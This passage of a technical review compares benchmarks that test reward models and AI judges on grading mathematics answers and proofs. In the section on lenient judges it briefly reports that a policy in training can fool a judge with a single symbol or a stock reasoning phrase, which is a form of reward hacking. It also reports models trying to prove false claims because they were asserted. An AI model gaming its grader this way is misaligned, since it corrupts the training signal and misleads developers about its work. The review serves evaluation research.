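In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6%. The gap is about 22 problems, too many to attribute to chance. Among the other generative judges, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the scalar model, with 85.2%, but Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below it, with 74.9%.

Malik and colleagues tried two ways of using generative models as judges and reported each model's better result. In the ranking format, the judge reads all four answers and names the best. In the rating format, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the highest rating wins. If the right answer ties for the highest rating, the judge gets one point divided by the number of tied answers.

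Gemini's published score of 89.8% suggests that it was using the rating format. A judge that names one answer gets each problem either right or wrong. With 183 problems, 164 right answers give 89.6% and 165 give 90.2%, so the published score almost certainly includes partial credit for tied ratings.

If so, Gemini did better than the best scalar model even though it rated each answer separately and lost credit whenever two ratings tied. This is encouraging for anyone who needs to judge a single answer, but the benchmark uses the ratings only to order the four answers to each problem. If the correct answer is rated highest, ratings of 9, 4, 4 and 3 earn the same credit as ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Someone who accepts every answer rated 6 or higher would keep the correct answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

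It is also unclear how much the new format changes the ranking of reward models. Across 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, overall scores on *RewardBench* and *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.97. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, which inflates the correlation, but it is still about 0.9 without them. Scores on the two benchmarks match less closely for models from other developers, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark. These are overall scores, so scores on the mathematics sections could be less closely correlated.

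*RewardEval*, a paper listed on the website of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presents the same benchmark as *RewardBench 2* under another name, so it is not independent support for this design. Its abstract matches that of *RewardBench 2* almost word for word, and an online catalogue of machine-learning papers lists the conference paper by Malik and colleagues under the original title.

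### Several right answers at once

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with more than one right answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should not strongly prefer some right answers over others. According to Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, the Ties score combines two conditions: every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

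Three invented reward models show how the conditions work:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Green (right) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Violet (right) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Lowest right answer minus brown | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Highest minus lowest right answer | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Right answers all above brown? | Yes | Yes | No |
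| Larger gap between right and wrong? | Yes | No | No |

Models A and B both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, and only the condition on the gaps distinguishes them. If a policy wrote these four answers during GRPO training, violet would get an advantage of +0.24 with model A's scores and −0.78 with model B's. Training with model B would therefore discourage a right answer because model B scores red higher.

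The same problem arises in mathematics whenever two solutions are correct but one is longer or uses a more familiar method. In the primes example, the invented reward model gave the full solution 2.0 and the answer 77 alone 1.0. But the Ties prompts are short questions with short answers, so they do not test whether a reward model gives two correct derivations similar scores.

### Lists labelled for something other than correctness

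Two other benchmarks use sets of answers and have a category called reasoning, but neither tests mathematics with checked answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses lists with one better answer and at least two worse ones, and a reward model must prefer the better answer to all the others. GPT-4 labeled the answers by rating each on a five-point scale, and for helpfulness its preferences matched human annotators' in 75.4% of sampled pairs. The reasoning category has 264 lists and ranges from logical deduction to decisions about people's feelings.

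*RMB* is still useful for comparing scores on lists with scores on pairs. Scores were on average 17.5% lower on lists, and they fell more for generative judges than for scalar models. In the helpfulness part, the generative judge Gemini 1.5 Pro and the scalar model InternLM2-20B-Reward both scored 76.3% on pairs, but on lists Gemini scored 53.6% and InternLM2 scored 58.5%.

A likely reason is that a scalar model's failures tend to occur in the same lists, as with RewardMATH, while generative judges in *RMB* compare the better answer with each rival separately and fail a list on a single inconsistent verdict. Pairwise accuracy hides this inconsistency, which matters to a developer choosing the best of many answers.

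*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports an even wider gap on reasoning. Its best scalar model chose the preferred answer in 65.85% of pairs but in only 41.96% of sets of four. The problems come from MATH and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, so a reader might conclude that the model often fails to find the correct solution.

Zhou and Li check the mathematics and code answers for correctness and then vary only their style, such as how formal, concise or technical they are. They rewrite the prompt to call for one of the four styles and label the answer in that style as preferred. A reward model that scored only correctness would have no basis for choosing among the four answers and would pick the preferred one about a quarter of the time.

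The gap is also expected. If scores follow the normal curves used earlier for RewardMATH, a pairwise accuracy of 65.85% implies about 42% on sets of four, almost exactly the reported figure. Zhou and Li take the lower scores on sets as a sign that reward models cannot reliably pick the best of several answers, but on the reasoning items, at least, the pairwise score already implied this.

They also tested consistency, which neither score measures, by phrasing each request in three ways and checking whether a reward model ranked the four answers in the same order each time. Averaged over all domains, their best scalar model did so for 58% of requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote out a full ranking did so for only 1.6%, and a 235-billion-parameter one for 16%, although the larger model's pairwise accuracy was almost the same as the scalar model's. Judges that rank a whole list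 at once may therefore give an unstable training signal even when their average accuracy is good.

### Scores that still depend on rivals

Sets of sampled answers are a better test for best-of-N than pairs. They expose wrong answers that the reward model overrates and that a single pair would probably miss. In PPE, the answers in each set also come from one policy, as they would in use. Sampled sets are closer than pairs to the groups that GRPO uses, although only Ties takes the distances between scores into account.

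But a prompt offset would not change any of these results, including the Ties score, which compares one gap with another. A perfect score on these sets, like a perfect pairwise score, would not show that a reward model can judge a single answer.

The data could support a stricter test. PPE labels each of its 81,760 answers, so anyone could compute the ROC area on the raw scores pooled across prompts, which would penalize a reward model for offsets between prompts. Restoring the prompts whose answers were all wrong would make this test harder, since a reward model would have to give every answer to those prompts a low score. In *RewardBench 2*, a single pass mark for all 183 mathematics problems would have to separate 183 right answers from 549 wrong ones. The share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected would be more informative there than plain accuracy, which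 would be 75% for a model that rejected every answer.

Neither change would update the answers. The models that generated them for PPE and the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2* all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

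## Judging answers written by reasoning models

Answers from reasoning models are harder to judge for two reasons. These models solve most of the problems in older benchmarks, so the answers worth checking are mostly to harder problems. Their wrong answers also tend to be fluent and well organised, with few of the slips that make a weaker model's errors easy to spot.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer 2,347 mathematics problems and then judge each other's answers one at a time, without reference answers. The researchers measured how often the judges caught mistakes using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Because the problems were the same, the difference must come from the answers.

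GPT-4.1-mini then searched the wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing final results. Wrong answers from stronger models were less likely to contain any of these flaws. A strong model that overlooks a case at the start tends to reason consistently from that mistake. The invented answer of 78 to the primes problem contains this kind of mistake. It counts 1 as a prime and every later step follows from that, so a judge that checks only whether the steps agree with each other will accept it.

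On harder problems, the judges rejected more right answers but did not consistently accept more wrong ones. Many judges work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are given, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own working.

Qwen3-32B wrote its answers for this study with thinking mode off, so we need Libra Bench for a test on the output of models that reason at length.

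### How Libra Bench works

Zhou and colleagues at Meituan started with problems that have reference answers, taken from the hardest level of MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They report 204 problems, but their table lists 134, 30 and 30, which add up to 194.

Five reasoning models answered each problem at least 64 times. They were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and two small Qwen models trained on R1's output. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 28.9% to 81.4%, so the collection includes mistakes by both weak and strong models.

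The next step was to label each answer as correct or incorrect. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program could match them against the reference. MATH-500 answers can be formulas, which are harder for a program to match, so three reasoning models compared each final result with the reference answer. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, about 0.15% of the total.

The team then removed the long working-out and kept only the final write-up that follows it. Finally, they balanced the set so that each model contributes as many right answers as wrong ones in each part:

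| Source | Problems | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 | 134 | 670 | 670 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 194 | 1,870 | 1,870 |

The 680 in the published table should be 670. Five models with 134 answers each make 670, and only 670 gives the stated total of 3,740 answers.

The answers are balanced so that half of each model's are wrong. A judge therefore can't tell whether an answer is correct by recognising which model wrote it, as it could with *RewardBench*'s mathematics pairs.

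A judge is given one problem and one answer, and must decide whether the answer is correct. Scalar reward models need a pass mark to do this, and pairwise training does not supply one, so the team chose the mark that gave each model its highest average accuracy on the benchmark. Generative judges graded each answer on a numerical scale, and the team reported the better result from two prompts. The team's own prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first and then compare it with the one given.

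### The scores

Thinking judges are generative judges built on reasoning models. The table shows the pointwise accuracy of ten of the models, in percent:

| Judge | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 57.2 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (scalar) | 73.6 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 66.6 |
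| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.8 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 69.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (thinking) | 75.9 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 80.2 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 82.2 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH (thinking) | 83.4 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 81.7 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.3% on *RewardBench* and 55.1% here. Even 55.1% overstates its ability, since choosing the pass mark after the fact would raise the result for purely random scores to about 51%.

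General-purpose models that judged without thinking scored between 50.9% and 69.1%, and those that thought first scored between 73.7% and 78.8%. The two groups contain different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison between two versions of the same judge, trained on the same pairs, one that reasons before choosing and one that answers at once. On *RewardBench*'s Reasoning section, thinking raised the score from 79.5% to 90.0% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 90.9% to 98.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On Chat Hard, thinking lowered the larger judge's score from 85.1% to 81.1%, so the benefit seems specific to problems that need working out.

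The advantage also holds when judges select the best of several answers. The 32-billion-parameter thinking judge picked one of PPE's 32 answers to each MATH problem through a knockout tournament and was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a version of the Skywork scalar model. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on mathematical reasoning, with most scalar models near 70% and generative ones above 90%. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a model judges a single answer. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*, for instance, is always given exactly two answers and cannot declare them equal.

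### Judges accept too much

The accuracy figures combine two kinds of error, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Libra Bench has 1,870 answers of each kind, so the published counts convert easily into rates:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.9% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.1% | 31.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.8% | 9.7% |
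| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 11.7% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 25.3% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 accepts about a third of the wrong answers and rejects about a tenth of the right ones. Surprisingly, GPT-4.1, which does not reason before judging, accepts slightly fewer wrong answers than R1. R1 is more accurate overall only because it accepts more of the right answers. The comparison isn't exact, since a stricter pass mark would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted but increase the number of right answers rejected. Still, it gives little reason to believe that reasoning alone corrects a judge's leniency.

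How much the leniency matters depends on how often the policy is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider a system that keeps sampling answers until the judge accepts one. In the long run, its accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call the improvement over the policy's own accuracy the verifier gain. With R1's error rates, the figures would be:

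| Policy's own accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 10% | 24% | 14 points |

On problems that the policy solves one time in ten, about three in four accepted answers would be wrong. R1's error rates would probably be higher on such problems, so the share of wrong answers is likely to be even larger. A developer who trains on hard problems without reference answers would often face this situation.

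Other studies find the same bias towards accepting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. For R1 on Libra Bench, the share is 78%.

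One exception is the scalar model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones in a test cited by *Checking the Checkers*. The wrong answers in that test were deliberately corrupted versions of right ones, and may be easier to catch than a strong model's own mistakes.

Judges seem to accept too many wrong answers partly because an answer shapes how they check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined this with ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of mistaken acceptances, the judge adopted the answer's proposed rule and worked through the answer's own examples, without testing the rule against the grid that mattered. The equivalent for the primes problem would be to re-add the list starting with 1 and confirm that it comes to 78.

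Libra Bench gives this explanation some support. Qwen3-32B accepted 44% of the wrong answers when the prompt asked only for a rating, and 32% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Its accuracy on right answers hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that answering first keeps the judge from being confused by the answer it is assessing.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. The review also describes simple tricks that a policy could discover during training. A single symbol, or a stock phrase that usually opens a line of reasoning, raised the rate of mistaken acceptance to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

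### Why good solvers tend to be good judges

The simplest explanation for the correlation that *Confidence as a Reward* found between solving and judging is that a judge can solve the problem itself and compare results, as with *RM-Bench*'s pairs. With single answers, a judge that solves a share *a* of the problems this way accepts a right answer with probability *a*. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, which happens at most 1 − *a* of the time. On a balanced set, its accuracy therefore lies between

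a and (1 + a) / 2

Both limits rise as the judge gets better at solving the problems. The lower limit applies when the judge always repeats the mistake in the answer, and the upper limit when it never does.

Real judges don't exactly follow this procedure of solving the problem and comparing results. The best of the five answering models solved 81.4% of AIME 2024. A judge that solved problems at that rate and only compared results would accept about 81% of the right answers and at most 19% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-32B accepted 88% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. This may be partly because right answers come more often from easier problems and wrong ones from harder ones. But the figures also fit a judge that sometimes abandons its own result for the one it is shown.

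Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that solving ability and judging accuracy were most closely linked on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% no matter how well the judge could solve them, presumably because even the best solvers failed too often. Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their judging accuracy on these differed by about ten percentage points, so knowing the right answer evidently does not guarantee that a judge will reject a persuasive wrong one.

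Judges have particular trouble catching mistakes they would make themselves. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges. Better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families, but they accepted more wrong answers written by themselves or by models from their own family.

Three of the judges tested on Libra Bench, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, also wrote three fifths of its answers. A fourth, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a larger model from the same family as the two that wrote the rest. All four were therefore partly judging their own answers or those of related models. The published results include no thinking judge from an unrelated family, which might accept fewer of the wrong answers.

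Training a model to judge can improve its judging beyond what its ability to solve problems provides. To build Libra-RM-32B-MATH, Zhou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's judgements that reached the right verdict and on a larger set of ordinary solutions. They then applied GRPO to a mixture of judging tasks and mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict or final answer and a deduction for excessive length. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which starts from the same model but has no special training as a judge, accepts 42.8% of wrong answers, compared with 25.3% for Libra-RM-32B-MATH. The two reject right answers about equally often.

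Adding the ordinary solutions in the first stage of training also raised accuracy on Libra Bench slightly, from 76.2% to 77.1%. This is consistent with a connection between solving problems and judging answers, but practice at judging helped much more.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) also offers some hope that a judge need not be as capable as the model it checks. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly.

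### What the fall in scores can be blamed on

Skywork's score falls from 94.3% on *RewardBench* to 55.1% on Libra Bench, but three differences between the benchmarks could each contribute to the drop. Libra Bench has harder problems, takes its answers from reasoning models, and shows the judge one answer instead of two.

PPE's pairs help to separate these causes, because ordinary policies wrote the answers. To compare the pairs with single answers, we can reuse the normal curves assumed for RewardMATH. If there are no prompt offsets, the best single pass mark then gives

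accuracy on single answers = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pairwise accuracy) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pairwise accuracy of 71% corresponds to 65% on single answers, for example. The last two columns of the table compare this estimate with the actual result on the MATH-500 part of Libra Bench:

| Judge | RewardBench Reasoning, pairs | PPE's MATH, pairs | Estimate for single answers | Libra Bench, MATH-500 |
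|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 98.1% | 63% | 59% | 55.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 97.3% | 71% | 65% | 57.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.8% | 70% | 64% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 86% | 78% | 64.9% |

The Skywork model's score falls by 42 points, 35 of them between the first two columns, which don't involve reasoning models or single answers, so most of the fall reflects how easy *RewardBench*'s pairs were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, does about as well on PPE's pairs as on *RewardBench*, but scores 13 points below the estimate for single answers.

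The remaining gap between estimate and result could come from the harder problems, from the reasoning models' more convincing mistakes, or, for the scalar models, from prompt offsets. The published results aren't enough to separate these causes. An experiment could separate them by having reasoning models and ordinary models answer the same problems, then testing each judge on those answers one at a time and in pairs.

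Fitting the pass marks to the labels is a weakness of the design, but it favours the scalar models. A developer has to choose the mark before seeing the labels, so accuracy in use would probably be lower. General-purpose judges also had a pass mark fitted on their rating scale, while Libra-RM used the mark from its training.

The choice of prompt made a larger difference for some judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.1% with one prompt and 45.9% with the other. Accepting every answer in a balanced set would score 50%, so the lower score probably includes replies in which the program found no usable grade. Differences of a point or two between judges therefore mean little, especially since each AIME part has only 30 problems.

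The ranking also calls for some caution because the benchmark's makers trained the top model. Libra-RM learned from judging tasks built the same way as the test, with the same prompt. Its results on other people's benchmarks are reassuring, though. The more general version, Libra-RM-32B, scored 96.3% on PPE's MATH pairs, about ten points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Zhou and colleagues removed the working-out from the answers in Libra Bench because it is full of trial and error that the usual training methods do not supervise. This makes the test realistic for a judge that sees only what a user would see. But Libra Bench therefore cannot show whether a judge would notice faulty reasoning in the working-out, where a reasoning model does most of its work.

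Deleting a model's reasoning before its answer is judged can leave the judge with little to check. The remaining write-up may state a result whose derivation was in the deleted part, and then the judge has to solve the problem itself. A judge can reject other answers just by reading them. In one published example, the task is to find a list of positive integers with a sum of 30, a unique mode of 9 and a whole-number median that is not in the list. The answer reports "extensive trial and error", proposes 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 9 and gives the sum of the squares as 208. It also states that the median is 4.5 and that this list was the closest the model could find.

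The labels depend only on the final result, as in *RM-Bench*. *PRIME* (2026), a later benchmark for mathematics and engineering, includes a set of answers with correct results but flawed derivations to test whether judges detect the flaws.

### Newer models and harder problems

AIME is no longer much of a challenge for current models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that continually tests language models on new mathematics problems. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT, another competition for strong high-school students. It also scored 80% on a set of 12 competition problems that none of the frontier models tested in August 2025 had solved, and 74% on questions from recent research papers.

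By the formula above, a judge that solved 97% of the problems and compared results would score at least 97% on the AIME parts of a test like Libra Bench. Problems at this level can still distinguish between small or scalar reward models, but they provide little evidence of how the strongest models would judge work they cannot do themselves.

Proofs are a harder test, because there is no short final answer to compare. MathArena had three models grade solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and people then reviewed all the grades:

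| Solutions by | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's grades were very close to the human grades. The other two judges were too generous, and none of the nine averages was below the human average. But all three judges ranked the solvers correctly, so a benchmark that tested only which solver was better would have missed an error of 19 points.

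Averages can also hide mistakes about individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a judge grades a proof after seeing only the proof and the olympiad problem. Judges did much worse at this than at ranking models by average grade over 30 problems, partly because errors in individual grades cancel out in an average. They also had reference solutions and marking guidelines in the ranking task. *QEDBENCH* (2026) extends such tests to university-level proofs. It compares grades from seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with those of human experts.

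*FormalRewardBench* (2026) uses formal proofs, which a computer can check. It contains 250 pairs with five kinds of planted error, and also reports pointwise accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the frontier models, scoring 78% on proofs with inserted Python code but 52% on proofs with minimal changes. GPT-5.2 scored between 34% and 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as low as 4%, which suggests that the scoring rule is stricter than a balanced choice between right and wrong. These figures are therefore not comparable with those from Libra Bench.

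Strong solvers can also be too ready to believe what they are told. In another MathArena test, models are asked to prove claims taken from recent papers and altered to be false. GPT-5.5 avoided offering a false proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. This is a test of solvers, but a model seems unlikely to be a strict judge if it tries to prove a false claim because someone has asserted it.

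A judge has to be very strict when right answers are rare. In *LemmaBench* (2026), language models tried to prove lemmas from current research, and a judge accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and upheld 67% to 83% of those the judge had accepted. A judge can accept far fewer wrong answers than R1, which accepted a third of them on Libra Bench, and still be wrong about a quarter of the proofs it accepts. For example, if it accepts 10 proofs in 100, a quarter of those are wrong, and it was right to reject nearly all of the other 90, then it accepted less than 3% of the wrong proofs.

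## Grading with a reference answer and grading individual steps

Libra Bench and most of the pairwise benchmarks label a mathematics answer by its final result and hide the reference answer from the judge. They therefore don't test two tasks that graders do in practice. In training with verifiable rewards, the grader has the reference answer and only needs to decide whether a response matches it. Developers who care about the reasoning as well as the result need a grader that can find a faulty step, even in a solution that ends with the right answer.

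### Where matching rules fail

Matching is easy for the primes problem, where the reference answer is 77. It is harder when a correct answer can take many forms. In an example from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), but "all real numbers except −4" is also correct. A rule that compares text rejects the English phrase. A rule that uses symbolic algebra can verify that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, but it will probably fail on the phrase too.

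In training, a mistaken rejection also affects what the policy learns. Suppose a policy writes four correct answers and the rule rejects one because it is written in words. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the rejected answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. If the rule had accepted all four, every advantage would be 0. The policy may learn to write answers in a form the rule accepts, which is harmless, but training also discourages whatever reasoning the rejected answer contained.

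Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by choosing only questions whose answers are numbers or standard algebraic objects, but this excludes many good questions. They can also have a language model do the matching. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad problems that have short answers. Gemini's grades matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 responses. It accepted one wrong answer and rejected eight right ones.

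### VerifyBench

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested graders on a wider range of answers. They collected problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and had 22 language models answer 8,000 of them. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the responses provisionally, and the researchers kept two apparently right and two apparently wrong responses to each question. At least two people then labelled each response, and a third settled any disagreement. The final set has 1,000 questions, split equally between four types of answer, with one right and one wrong response to each question. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and one response.

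VerifyBench-Hard concentrates on disputed cases. Eighteen open models wrote about 1.45 million responses, five strong models graded them, and the researchers looked for cases where the five split three to two. People labelled 2,000 of these, and 1,000 remained after the removal of unsuitable ones. The table gives each grader's accuracy in percent:

| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | VerifyBench-Hard |
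|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |

The average score for math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, understates how well it works for mathematics. Half of the responses are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. Scores of 19.4% and 8.6% therefore suggest that the benchmark counts a missing verdict as an error. In training, a wrong response that the checker couldn't parse would correctly get no reward. The scores on numbers and expressions are a fairer guide, though math-verify still misjudges more than a quarter of the expressions.

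Scores on VerifyBench-Hard also need careful interpretation. Of its 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejected every response would score 70.9%, less than two points below GPT-4o. At most three of the five models that chose the cases can be right about any one case, so the five can average no more than 60% unless their verdicts change between runs. Their published scores average 60.6%. VerifyBench-Hard can help compare graders on disputed cases, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary ones.

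The errors mostly come from comparing the form of two answers instead of their meaning. When an answer consists of several numbers, their order usually doesn't matter, but graders often reject a response that lists them in a different order. They also reject expressions that would match the reference answer after simplification. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94.8% on numerical answers overall but 87.1% on those with several values, and 78.1% on equations. Questions with more than one correct option were also harder than average, as were text answers that match the reference only in meaning.

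The reference answer makes the task much easier. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Yan and colleagues also paired each question's two responses and tested scalar reward models on the pairs without the reference answer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which they list at 93.3% on *RewardBench*, scored 63.5% on these pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model specialised for mathematics, scored lower on *RewardBench* (82.1%) but higher on these pairs (78.0%). A developer choosing between the two by *RewardBench* score would have picked the one that is much worse at recognising correct answers.

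### Right answers from wrong steps

As noted earlier, a solution with faulty steps can still earn the full verifiable reward. In this invented solution to the primes problem, it does so because two errors cancel:

| Step | Text | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The primes less than 20 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. | Wrong, because 1 is not a prime |
| 2 | The single digits add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18. | Correct sum, but of a wrong list |
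| 3 | The others add up to 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 59. | Wrong, because the sum is 60 |
| 4 | The total is 18 + 59 = 77. | Correct sum, and it matches the reference answer |

The first error adds 1 to the total and the second takes it away.

Solutions that reach the right final answer through a faulty step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked 1,700 solutions with right final answers, written by 12 open models. The share with at least one faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which also contains olympiad-level problems. These were 2024 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so current models may do better. The count also includes missing justifications, which some readers would forgive. But the share rose with difficulty for every model, and no model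 had a notably higher rate than the others.

If GPT-4o's right answers in *RM-Bench* contained faulty steps as often as these models' answers to MATH problems, about 100 of the benchmark's 529 mathematics problems would have a flawed chosen answer. A judge that detected the flaw might even pick the rejected answer, and be marked wrong, if that answer's mistake was less obvious.

### Finding the first wrong step

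ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find these errors. It has 3,400 solutions, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones. The grader must name the first faulty step or report that there is none. In the primes example, the correct response is step 1. The benchmark ignores later steps because it is debatable whether they count as errors. Step 2, for example, adds correctly, but its numbers include one that isn't prime.

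Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labeled each solution, consulting the reference solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more annotators until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions that never reached agreement, about 30% of the total. These probably include some of the hardest cases, so the benchmark may be easier than the work it represents.

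The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean is low when either share is low, so a grader that accepted every solution would score zero. Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 96.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 31.7, whereas a plain average would be 57.7.

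The table lists average scores from ProcessBench and from two later papers that ran it. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a mathematical comparison for its own test of science and logic, and *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a new process reward model.

| Grader | Tested | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 2024 | 31.5 |
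| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B (process reward model) | 2026 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 2026 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 2026 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, thinking | 2026 | 84.4 |

Math-Shepherd scored low because of how its developers labelled the training steps. They rated each step by how often solutions that continued from it reached the right final answer, so a wrong step counts as good if it still tends to lead to that answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on steps labelled by people, scored 25 points higher, although the two models also differ in other ways.

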